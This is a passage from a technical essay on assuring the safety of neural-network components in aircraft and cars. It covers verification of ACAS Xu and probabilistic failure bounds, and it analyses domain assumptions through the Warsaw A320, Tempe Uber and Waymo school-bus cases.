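Engineers can avoid the problem of pixels by giving the network measured quantities instead. The best-known example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a large table, which others then compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small networks. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

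With such inputs, a specification is easy to write. One property requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a tool for proving such properties. The networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that each unit is linear in either case, so a proof could consider every combination of cases. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Reluplex first solves the linear part of the problem while ignoring the two cases, then handles individual units only as needed.

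This was enough to verify various properties of the ACAS Xu networks. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists 186 combinations of network and property, and reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished.

All these properties concern a single run of a network, but the requirement that the aircraft do not collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop under favourable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

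Bak and Tran work backwards from the collisions. They round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network sees them, and divide all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and run the network on the rounded states to check whether it would have given the advice that leads to the collision. They repeat this second by second, and if no earlier states remain, that group of collisions cannot occur. If the path leads back to when the aircraft were still out of range of each other, the rounded system is unsafe, and Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

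They usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path when the system advised a turn that brought it back. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

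A network can satisfy a property at every step while the loop is unsafe. In the lane-keeping example, this happens with perfect perception and no wind if the designer sets k to 2.5 instead of 0.5. The controller always steers towards the centre, so the property "if the car is to the right of the centre, steer left" holds for every input. But the car overshoots the centre by more each time. From an offset of 0.2 m, it goes to −0.3 m, 0.45 m and −0.675 m, then leaves the permitted range at 1.01 m.

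The verified properties of ACAS Xu leave similar gaps. "Advise a turn" does not require the turn to be sharp enough or in the right direction, does not prevent the next advisory from undoing the turn, and does not cover an intruder approaching from behind. The component meets its specification S, but S and the domain assumptions D do not entail the requirement R, because nobody derived S from R.

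Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors and immediate turns, so any collision they find cannot be due to sensor error or a slow pilot and is strong evidence against the prototype. Their proof of safety is much weaker evidence because it relies on the same assumptions. It also covers only aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, checks for collisions only once a second, and applies only to the system with rounding. Bak and Tran suggest adding the rounding to the real system, which would then behave like a large lookup table and be easier to certify. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table, so this would partly defeat their purpose, but they would still take up much less memory than the original table.

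Simulation would probably have missed the rarer failures. When the altitude difference was changing, 1.5 million random encounters produced an average of 0.07 collisions. In 150 million such encounters, the fastest aircraft that collided flew at 343 feet per second, whereas Bak and Tran's method found a collision at 964 feet per second.

### Scale and the missing camera

ACAS Xu was a favourable case for proof because each network had only 300 units and the system used no camera. Researchers still use these networks to test new methods. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses them to estimate how likely a network is to violate one single-step property, and one of the methods it compares timed out on every network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses open-source networks modelled on the same family of systems. Li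 and colleagues, by contrast, describe their landing and drone software as well beyond what network verification tools can handle, so they treat it as a black box.

A proof about the closed loop also requires knowing which images the camera can produce in each state, so better tools for analyzing networks would not be enough. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) avoids modeling the camera, much as a contract does. It combines the controller and the state estimator into one closed loop whose only external input is the perception error, and calculates which states could become unsafe under the worst errors within a given range. Someone must still show that the real errors stay within that range.

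Other researchers put a model of the camera into the proof. They train a second network, called a world model, to generate the image that the camera would take in a given state. The proof can then include the real perception network or vision-based controller instead of a contract that describes its behaviour. But the proof deals with sets of states, and the set of possible images grows larger than it should at every layer of the generating network.

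Many world models also take random numbers as input, so that they can generate several images for one state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that these numbers make verification harder, because they have no physical meaning and engineers must allow a wide range for them. Its method removes them and generates exactly one image per state. The paper tests the method on a simulated braking car and three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, which are small systems compared with a car in a city. A model with one image per state also cannot represent the same stretch of road both at noon and at dusk, unless the state includes the lighting.

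*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the random input, so it has to calculate bounds that hold for all the input's permitted values. It first looks for failures by simulating the system with many sampled starting states and random inputs, then calculates step by step which states are reachable from the regions still in doubt.

A world model moves the conformance gap from the perception network to the generated images. The proof applies to the real vehicle only if those images cover what its camera will record. That coverage may be harder to test than a contract. An engineer can compare a position error with a limit of 0.7 m, but there is no comparable limit on how much a generated image may differ from a real one. A few changed pixels can alter a network's output.

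Incomplete conformance also has practical consequences. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a contract in reverse during driving, to infer from each report which true states are possible and to act on the most dangerous one. In 33 of 45 simulated scenarios where a car with cruise control and lane keeping had violated its safety requirement, this correction prevented the violation. The researchers suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the sets of possible states, which they had learned from data, did not always contain the true state.

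## Arguments with probabilistic guarantees

Any perception network that works from camera images will sometimes violate its specification S, so engineers can claim at most that it meets S with some probability. The requirement R then also holds only with some probability, which they have to calculate or estimate.

### A bound on the probability of failure

If D and S entail R, then R can fail only if D or S fails. This limits how often R can fail:

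P(not R) ≤ P(not D) + P(D and not S)

The two cases on the right cannot occur together, so we can add their probabilities without assuming that D and S fail independently. All the probabilities must refer to the same unit. If the unit is a trip, S must describe what the component does over the whole trip, not in a single image.

Suppose D includes the assumption that the road is dry, but the road is wet on one trip in 1,000. The table shows how the limit changes when engineers improve either the component or the assumption.

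| D fails | D holds but S fails | Limit on failures of R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 1 trip in 100,000 | 101 trips in 100,000 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 1 trip in 1,000,000 | 100.1 trips in 100,000 |
| 1 trip in 2,000 | 1 trip in 100,000 | 51 trips in 100,000 |

Making the component ten times as reliable lowers the limit by less than 1 per cent, while halving the number of trips on which D fails roughly halves it.

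The true failure rate may be far below the limit, because most trips on a wet road end without a collision. If R still holds on 99 in 100 such trips, wet roads contribute only 1 failure in 100,000 trips, and the component's reliability matters again. But engineers need separate evidence for that 99 per cent, since the argument from D and S does not cover trips where D is false.

### Why a miss rate per image is not enough

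Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of the pedestrians in its test images, and the car is in danger if the detector misses the same pedestrian in five consecutive images. If misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in any given five consecutive images is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. A pedestrian who is in view for three seconds at 30 images a second appears in 90 images, which contain 86 runs of five, so the probability of danger during the whole encounter is below 1 in 100 million.

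But the misses may depend on the pedestrian. If the detector never recognises one pedestrian in a hundred and always recognises the others, the chance of five consecutive misses is 1 in 100. A detector whose misses are independent can also have a recall of 99 per cent, so you cannot tell from recall alone which kind the car has.

Even a much smaller group of undetectable pedestrians would make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose the detector never recognises one pedestrian in 10,000, and its other misses are independent. The undetectable pedestrians account for only 1 per cent of all misses, so they barely affect recall. Yet they raise the chance of five consecutive misses to at least 1 in 10,000, a million times the figure for independent misses. The calculations by Salay and colleagues and by Pai treat misses as independent, so they could be wrong by similar factors.

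In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) defines the criterion for a pedestrian detector over sequences of images. In any sequence of N images, the detector must detect each pedestrian within the critical range often and accurately enough to avoid a collision. Developers have to choose N and the other limits for each application. Burton also notes that software that processes the detector's output may be able to filter out scattered errors, but consecutive errors can be harder to notice.

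The same problem affects backup components. Suppose a car has two detectors, each of which misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car is unsafe only if both miss the same pedestrian. Both will miss one pedestrian in a million if they fail independently, but up to one in 1,000 if the same pedestrians are hard for both to detect. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) says that deriving the reliability each of two such components needs is an open problem, because a hard input is likely to make both fail.

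### How much testing a failure rate needs

Engineers can avoid assumptions about successive images by counting whole encounters with pedestrians. An encounter fails if the detector violates its specification at any point during it. If the failure probability is p and encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough failure-free encounters to make this chance at most 5 per cent:

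n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956 encounters. A detector with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many without a failure. If one encounter fails, the engineers need about 47,000 in total. If they retrain the network to correct the failure, they must start again unless they can show that the earlier results still apply to the new network.

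A large set of images can contain few separate encounters. If 30,000 test images show 300 pedestrians, with 100 images of each, and whether the system misses a pedestrian depends only on the pedestrian, then the images amount to only 300 independent tests. Even with no misses, they support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

Zhao and colleagues try to reduce the amount of testing by also using evidence from the network's development. They measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand (pfd), where a demand is an input that the network has to process:

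pfd = Σₓ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} · O(x)

Here N(x) is the network's answer for input x and f(x) is the correct answer. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. O(x) is the operational profile, which gives the probability that x occurs in use. An error on a common input therefore counts more than an error on a rare one.

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible value of the pfd and updates these probabilities as operating data arrive. Few assessors can justify so many probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a convenient default, such as treating all values as equally likely, can make the result dangerously optimistic. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which has three steps:

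1. The assessor makes one limited claim, for instance to be 90 per cent confident that the pfd is at most 1 in 100,000.
2. The method considers all starting probabilities that fit this claim and selects those that give the worst result.
3. It updates them with the record of failures and successes in operation.

Suppose the assessor wants to show that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the 90 per cent all lies at a pfd of 1 in 100,000 and the remaining 10 per cent lies just above 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence is

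0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.957

where 0.905 and 0.368 are the chances of passing 10,000 demands at the two failure rates. The assessor thus reaches about 96 per cent confidence with a third of the 30,000 tests. (This is a probability that the claim is true, whereas the earlier 95 per cent concerns how often a bad detector would pass.) If the evidence from development justifies only 50 per cent confidence at the start, the same 10,000 demands raise it to just 71 per cent.

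How many tests can be avoided therefore depends on the evidence for the initial claim. Zhao and colleagues seek this evidence in how developers built, trained and verified the network, including proofs of robustness. Such proofs are weak evidence about the probability of failure on demand (pfd), because a locally robust network can still be wrong.

They also allow an assessor to start with some confidence that the network is perfect, an idea from the assurance of conventional software. Two of them later wrote with Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), that a perfect network for a real-world application is unlikely because failures are too easy to find.

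The published theorems assume that demands are independent and that the operational profile stays constant. Zhao and colleagues report a belief that dependence between demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but say that this needs further study. For a detector, they treat each camera image as a demand, and the example with 300 pedestrians suggests that dependence can then have a very large effect. The belief is more plausible if each demand is a separate encounter.

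### Separate figures for each condition

One reason why misses occur together is that successive images share the same conditions. A network that is unreliable in the dark will make many errors in a row at night, and an overall error rate hides this. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, therefore calculate separate error rates for each condition and use them in a model of the closed loop. Their method has five steps:

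1. An expert lists the conditions, such as bright and dark, and supplies sensor data for each.
2. For each condition and each true state of the vehicle, the researchers count how often the network gives each possible output. These frequencies replace the sensor and the network in the model.
3. They combine the frequencies with models of the controller and the vehicle's motion. The result is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state in one time step.
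4. They define a scenario as one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps. For each starting state, they calculate the probability of an error during the scenario (the list b) and the probabilities of the possible end states (the matrix A).
5. They join scenarios together. The probability of an error during two scenarios in a row is b₁ + A₁b₂, because the end states of one are the starting states of the next.

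One case study also uses TaxiNet, the taxiway network. An error means that the aircraft exceeds the same limits on distance and heading as in the study by Păsăreanu and colleagues. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. Its wrong outputs in the dark often followed a pattern. When the aircraft was slightly to one side of the centreline and heading straight, TaxiNet gave the correct output 125 times, but 765 times it placed the aircraft on the centreline and turned to one side.

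The table shows the highest probability of an error over two scenarios of 20 steps each. The probability that the aircraft starts in the middle of the taxiway, heading straight, is at least 90 per cent.

| Light in the two scenarios | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

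The pooled model treats the light as if it changed at random from one step to the next, but light at an airport does not change that way. The model's risk estimate is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and little more than half the correct value for one that taxis in the dark. An operator who saw only the pooled estimate would not know that most of the risk comes from taxiing in the dark.

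Engineers often do not know the order of the conditions in advance. Watson and colleagues look for a restriction on the probabilities of the starting states that still holds after any of the scenarios, provided that no error has occurred. This works like an inductive invariant, but for probabilities instead of states. If the restriction keeps the chance of an error in each scenario to at most ε, the chance over k scenarios in any order is at most

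1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The restriction found for repeated bright scenarios has ε = 1 per cent, which limits the chance of an error over ten scenarios to 9.6 per cent. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, ε is 30.6 per cent, and the resulting limit of 97.4 per cent over ten scenarios is practically useless.

The second case study is a simulated model racing car that uses lidar, and the conditions are the shapes of the track segments. From a similarly favourable start, the probability of an error was at most 6.9 per cent over four right turns, 33.8 per cent over four left turns and zero over four straight segments. It stays at zero for any number of straight segments. Developers could use these results to decide which track suits the car and what to improve.

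Watson and colleagues say readers should take the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are simplified. A more basic limitation is that the Markov chain draws a new perception output at each step, using only the condition and the vehicle's state. If an oil stain on the taxiway misleads the network in ten images in a row, the chain treats the ten errors as independent. Splitting the data by light removes one shared cause of errors but leaves any that nobody has listed. The method also treats the measured frequencies as exact, even when they come from only a few images.

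### Keeping track of how little is known

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and gives the component a contract. The contract's assumptions state how likely each situation is, and its guarantees state how reliable the component is in each one. To account for small samples, the paper attaches a measure of uncertainty to each of these figures.

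The calculations use subjective logic, which separates the evidence for a claim, the evidence against it and the uncertainty that remains. If a detector has found r people out of n in a situation, the standard settings give

estimated recall = (r + 1) / (n + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2)

With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the observed recall and the uncertainty approaches 0.

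Herd and colleagues tested this on YOLOv12, an object detector, with images from a public collection of driving recordings. The table gives some of their results for detecting people.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
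| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is almost the same as the one for clear days and hides the low recall in fog. Herd and colleagues also combined the situations into one overall figure, weighted by how often each occurs. The estimate was again 0.653, but its uncertainty was about 21 times that of the pooled figure. By the formula above, roughly 1,150 observations in a single situation would give the same uncertainty, although the data set contains 24,650.

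They class fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where recall seems adequate but needs more testing, although their own data suggest that recall there is poor. If the 22 observations were independent, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval would be only about 45 per cent, well below the 65 per cent for clear days. More images would give a better estimate of recall, but there is already reason not to use the detector in such fog.

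The observations may not be independent, however, because several people can appear in one image. Herd and colleagues accept that failures may cluster in particular situations, such as when people wear dark clothing at night. They also count missing a distant person the same as missing one directly in front of the car.

CUBICS can keep learning after deployment. A car can run the detector in shadow mode, where its outputs have no effect on the driving, and add each success or failure to the record. If the situation is uncertain, the car divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, with an 80 per cent chance of rain, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

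Mistakes in identifying the situation affect the estimate most where data are scarce. When the researchers wrongly assigned even a few results from clear days to fog at dawn, the estimate for fog rose visibly. The starting assumption also matters more when data are scarce. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic moved the estimate from 0.217 to 0.283 in fog but only from 0.6499 to 0.6503 on clear days.

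Defining the situations more finely would capture more shared causes of failure, but most situations would then have little or no data. The overall figure also leaves out any situation that nobody listed. So far, Herd and colleagues have applied the method to one component at a time and have not combined the contracts of several components into a claim about a car.

### Combining proofs, assumptions and tests

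*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for combining several components in one argument. Engineers describe a system as a set of components with contracts and attach evidence to each contract. A computer-checked proof gives a contract a probability of 1, while simulated runs give a lower limit on the probability, with a stated confidence. Engineers can also assume a contract, with whatever probability they can defend. The tool calculates a limit for the whole system and lists the evidence behind it.

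Their main example is a car with automatic emergency braking that must stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead. Three sensors measure the distance, and the car uses the middle one of the three readings:

- The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide.
- The laser sensor's manufacturer guarantees the same in weather without rain or snow.
- The camera system, which represents a learned component, has no guarantee.

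If both guarantees apply, the middle reading is also within 0.1 m of the true distance, whatever the camera reports, because it is either the radar or laser reading or a value between them. Vin and colleagues proved this part, which covers 35 per cent of the simulated situations, and spent all their simulation time on the other 65 per cent. They could split the situations this way because the width of the other car and the weather are known before a simulation starts.

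After eight hours of simulation, the perception contract held with a probability of at least 95.59 per cent. The researchers proved that the control software brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. They assumed that full braking slows the car as specified with a probability of at least 99 per cent, on the grounds that a manufacturer could test this separately. The tool combined these figures as follows:

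95.59% + 99.00% − 100% = 94.59%

The reasoning is the same as for the bound on P(not R). Perception fails at most 4.41 per cent of the time and the brakes at most 1 per cent, so the probability that either fails is at most 5.41 per cent, even if their failures are related. Fifteen minutes of simulation with the manufacturers' guarantees gave a better result than the 91.55 per cent from eight hours without them.

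The researchers multiplied two confidences of 99.9 per cent to get the stated confidence of 99.8 per cent. Multiplying them requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent, but that assumption makes little difference here. Without it, the two chances of a wrong limit, 0.1 per cent each, add up to 0.2 per cent, so the confidence is still at least 99.8 per cent.

A contract in ScenicProver counts as satisfied whenever its assumptions fail, so the 94.59 per cent figure means only that P(D and not R), the probability that the domain assumptions hold but the requirement is violated, is at most 5.41 per cent. To limit P(not R), the total probability of a violation, engineers would have to add the probability that the assumptions are false. For the whole car, this includes the probability that either car drives faster than 5.4 m/s, or about 19 km/h.

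In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind and must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor. Vin and colleagues assumed that its two position estimators and its motors perform as specified when satellite reception is good and the wind is light enough. From this they proved that the drone is safe in those conditions, which made up 53 per cent of the simulated situations. In eight hours, they ran 1,738 simulations of the other conditions without a failure. The tool counted another 1,980 situations as passed because the proof covered them, and from the total of 3,718 it calculated a lower limit of 99.81 per cent on the probability that the drone stays safe. Simulating the whole drone for the same length of time, without using the proof, produced 1,752 runs without a failure and a lower limit of 99.61 per cent.

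More than half of the passes counted toward the higher limit are therefore situations that nobody simulated. The calculation also treats the assumptions about the estimators and motors as certain. If violations of these assumptions caused a failure on as few as one flight in 250 in good conditions, the advantage over plain testing would disappear.

Neither example uses a neural network to process images. The camera in the braking example returns the true distance with a small random error, so it never repeatedly misses the same car. The examples show how to combine evidence correctly, but the resulting limits hold only for the simulated systems. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

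The researchers spent considerable time writing the proofs for the braking example by hand. An AI coding assistant wrote the proofs for the drone example within minutes, and a separate program checked them.

### From test results to failure rates in use

Burton describes what remains uncertain after all this evidence is in. His starting point is a contract: whenever an input meets the assumptions A, the component's output must meet the guarantee G. Nobody can prove this for every possible input to a pedestrian detector, so he replaces it with an acceptance criterion:

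P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the lowest acceptable probability. The probability on the left has to weight each input by how often it occurs in the operational design domain. Burton says that nobody can fully know these weights for something as complex as automated driving. Developers therefore use the component's failure rate on test inputs as a substitute.

The failure rate in use can differ considerably from the rate measured in testing. Suppose a detector fails in 1 per cent of encounters at night and 0.1 per cent by day. If developers test it on equal numbers of each, they will measure a failure rate of 0.55 per cent. The rate will be 0.19 per cent for a car that makes 10 per cent of its trips at night, and 0.91 per cent for one that makes 90 per cent at night.

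Burton's causal model traces how a failure comes about. A cause, such as too few training images of people in dark clothing, leaves a weakness in the network. A triggering condition, such as a person in a black coat at night, exposes the weakness, and the network misses the person. If no later check corrects the error, the car may act unsafely. Burton distinguishes four kinds of evidence, which apply at different points in this chain:

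- direct measurements of the failure rate
- tests that look for particular weaknesses, such as errors that persist over several images
- checks during operation, along with the share of errors that they catch
- measures during design, such as better training data or a narrower operational design domain

One kind of evidence is usually not enough. A failure rate from tests is more convincing if developers also know why the failures happen and can show that later checks catch them. They have to show what share of each type of error the checks catch, because a plausibility check that removes most false detections may do nothing about missed pedestrians.

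Even with all four kinds of evidence, someone has to infer from test results that the car will be safe enough on the road. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible. His formulas show where the leap occurs but not how large it is, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the same evidence is enough.

Bensalem and colleagues want to replace part of this judgement with calculation. They argue that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for systems with learned components, because formal verification cannot handle large networks and no complete specification exists. This claim is fair for camera-based systems but too sweeping for small networks such as those of ACAS Xu. They conclude that developers should aim for provable statistical guarantees, such as a high probability that the system will run for the next hour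 without failing.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a research programme in which developers first examine and test the whole system and then analyse the network in detail. Developers search for failures, use them to improve the network, and calculate a guarantee only when further searching brings no improvement. Requirements would pass down from the system to the network, and statistical guarantees would pass back up. They list as open questions how to break down a measure for the whole system into measures for its parts, and how guarantees about the parts add up to a claim about the system.

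The main objection to all these methods is that their figures hold in operation only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs the system receives there. This also applies to provable statistical guarantees, since the proof covers only the distribution from which the tests were drawn. Dividing the data into situations helps when developers know how often each situation occurs, but the images within each situation must still be typical of those in operation.

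A mismatch between the tests and the road can raise the bound on P(not R). Suppose 30,000 failure-free encounters have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one in 1,000 encounters on the road is of a kind that the tests did not include, the detector might fail in all of those, and the overall failure rate could be as high as 11 in 10,000. Ten times as many failure-free tests of the same kind would only reduce this to about 10 in 10,000.

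Testing in shadow mode reduces the mismatch because the inputs come from real roads. But a human or another system is driving, so the detector's errors do not affect what the camera records next. The recordings will therefore contain few of the situations that follow from those errors, such as a pedestrian two metres ahead of a car that has not begun to brake.

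## Domain assumptions and how they fail

A failure rate measured in tests applies to the road only if the road resembles the tests. Similarly, a proof about a car that brakes at 6 m/s² applies to a real car only if its brakes are that good. In both cases, an assumption carries a result about a model over to the real system. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this step as a formula:

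(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the data engineers used at design time, w is the real system, e is the environment it operates in, and u is all four together. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, if the model and its data have the property Ĝ, and the assumption A holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system has the matching property G in its environment.

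In the braking example, Ĝ is the result that the modelled car stops in 26.25 m, and G is the claim that the real car does so on a real street. A includes the statement that the real brakes achieve at least 6 m/s². Because A is about both the model and the world, nobody can establish it by studying the model alone.

Li and colleagues also require that an assumption could be either true or false. This rules out contradictory assumptions, which make a guarantee vacuous, and statements that no observation could refute, such as "the environment behaves reasonably".

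### What researchers assume

The same survey examined the assumptions researchers make in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are systems such as cars and robots in which software controls physical equipment. It extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and gave each assumption one or more subject tags, 637 in all.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of tags | Examples |
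|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The model has a form that suits the analysis; it matches the real system |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Behaviour of other road users; types of fault; accuracy of a simulator |
| Physical | 18.7% | Limits of the brakes; timing; the set of starting states |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Limits on sensor noise; reliability of detection |

Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions supported safety guarantees less often than performance guarantees. Researchers seldom stated assumptions about neural networks, even when their system contained one. Those they did state mostly concerned properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how quickly the output can change with the input. One paper proved safety under the sensing assumption that at most k of any m successive measurements go missing. This assumption rules out long runs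 of missed images, which a limit on the average miss rate would allow.

The percentages reflect the assumptions researchers write down, which may differ from the ones their results depend on. Li and colleagues assigned the tags by hand and acknowledge that the most common tag, for the choice of mathematical model, may include some statements about sensing. Their search also favoured papers on modelling and verification over papers on perception. Even so, someone reading a safety proof that states no assumption about the camera cannot tell whether the proof needs none or its author left it out.

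They recommend that researchers state what they require of the sensors and show how relaxing that requirement changes the result, as the lane-keeping example did for stronger gusts.

### A false physical assumption: Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, although its braking software worked as designed. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions built into that software:

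- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, extended only if both main landing-gear legs were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Compressing a leg took a load of at least 6,300 kg.
- The thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, worked only if both legs were compressed.

These conditions keep the devices from operating in flight, and the pilots could not override them. The designers needed to know whether the aircraft was on the runway, but the software had only sensor readings. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, recommends separate names for a condition in the world and its sensed counterpart, such as "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown". Separate names make it obvious that the argument must assume the two conditions agree.

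At Warsaw, the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal because other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They also had a strong tailwind. The right main gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left one touched down nine seconds later, 755 m further on. During those nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway but its software did not register the landing, so the spoilers and reversers started to operate only after the left gear touched down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

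*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that the wings still carried 49.5 of the aircraft's almost 59 tonnes at 149 knots, its airspeed when the nose wheel came down. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both main legs takes 12.6 tonnes. According to Leyman, even a perfectly level landing at that speed would therefore have delayed the spoilers by about four seconds. The condition on wheel speed did not help either, because the tyres slid on the water instead of spinning up.

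In the formula D, S ⊢ R, premise D was false. The system satisfied S, and R would have followed if an aircraft on the runway always compressed both legs or spun up its wheels.

Leyman also calculated where the aircraft would have stopped under different conditions:

| Change | Stopping point, measured from the start of the runway |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| One main leg and the nose wheel are enough to trigger braking | 2,745 m |
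| The tyres do not slide on the water | about 2,350 m |
| Speed and tailwind are at the limits in Lufthansa's manual, and the wings are level | 2,225 m |

Any of these changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, although the different trigger would have done so by only 55 m. (Leyman's discussion gives 2,510 m for that case, but in his table this figure also assumes that the tyres do not slide.)

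The official finding was that the crew's decisions caused the accident and that the aircraft's design affected what they could do. The tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The assumption that pilots land within the limits was therefore false too.

Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots in windshear, while Airbus's allowed 15. Leyman calculated that the braking logic would work up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, which left a margin of 8 knots under the Airbus limit. By raising the limit in its manual, Lufthansa had reduced that margin to 3 knots.

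### A situation left out of the design: Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 100 m away, and it could have stopped from 44 mph in about 41 m within its own braking limits.

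The car did not brake because its software never correctly predicted her path. It classified her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Several rules made this confusion dangerous:

- Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when it predicted a new path.
- It treated unknown objects as stationary.
- It could assume that a newly recognised bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane.
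- It gave pedestrians away from crosswalks no destination. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed speed, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Here D and S did not entail R, because both could be true while the car hit a pedestrian. The software reported no faults during the trip, and the road, speed and darkness were all within the conditions that Uber had set for testing. If S had required correct classification, S would have failed too. But no detector classifies everything correctly, and this design started over each time an object's classification changed.

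An engineer could make the argument valid by adding the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, but that assumption was false in Tempe. The central reservation had what looked like a brick path across it and four signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk. A later count found 66 pedestrians in a day along that stretch of road, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

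The design also relied on the operator. When an emergency required hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car only slowed gradually and sounded an alert. The operator had been streaming a television show and looked up about one second before the 39 mph impact.

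Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history after reclassifying it and brakes hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the change would repair S for this crash, but the claim is the company's own and covers only one situation.

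### Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026

American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a driverless Waymo taxi driving around such a bus. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 further cases, including one in which a pupil was still in the road.

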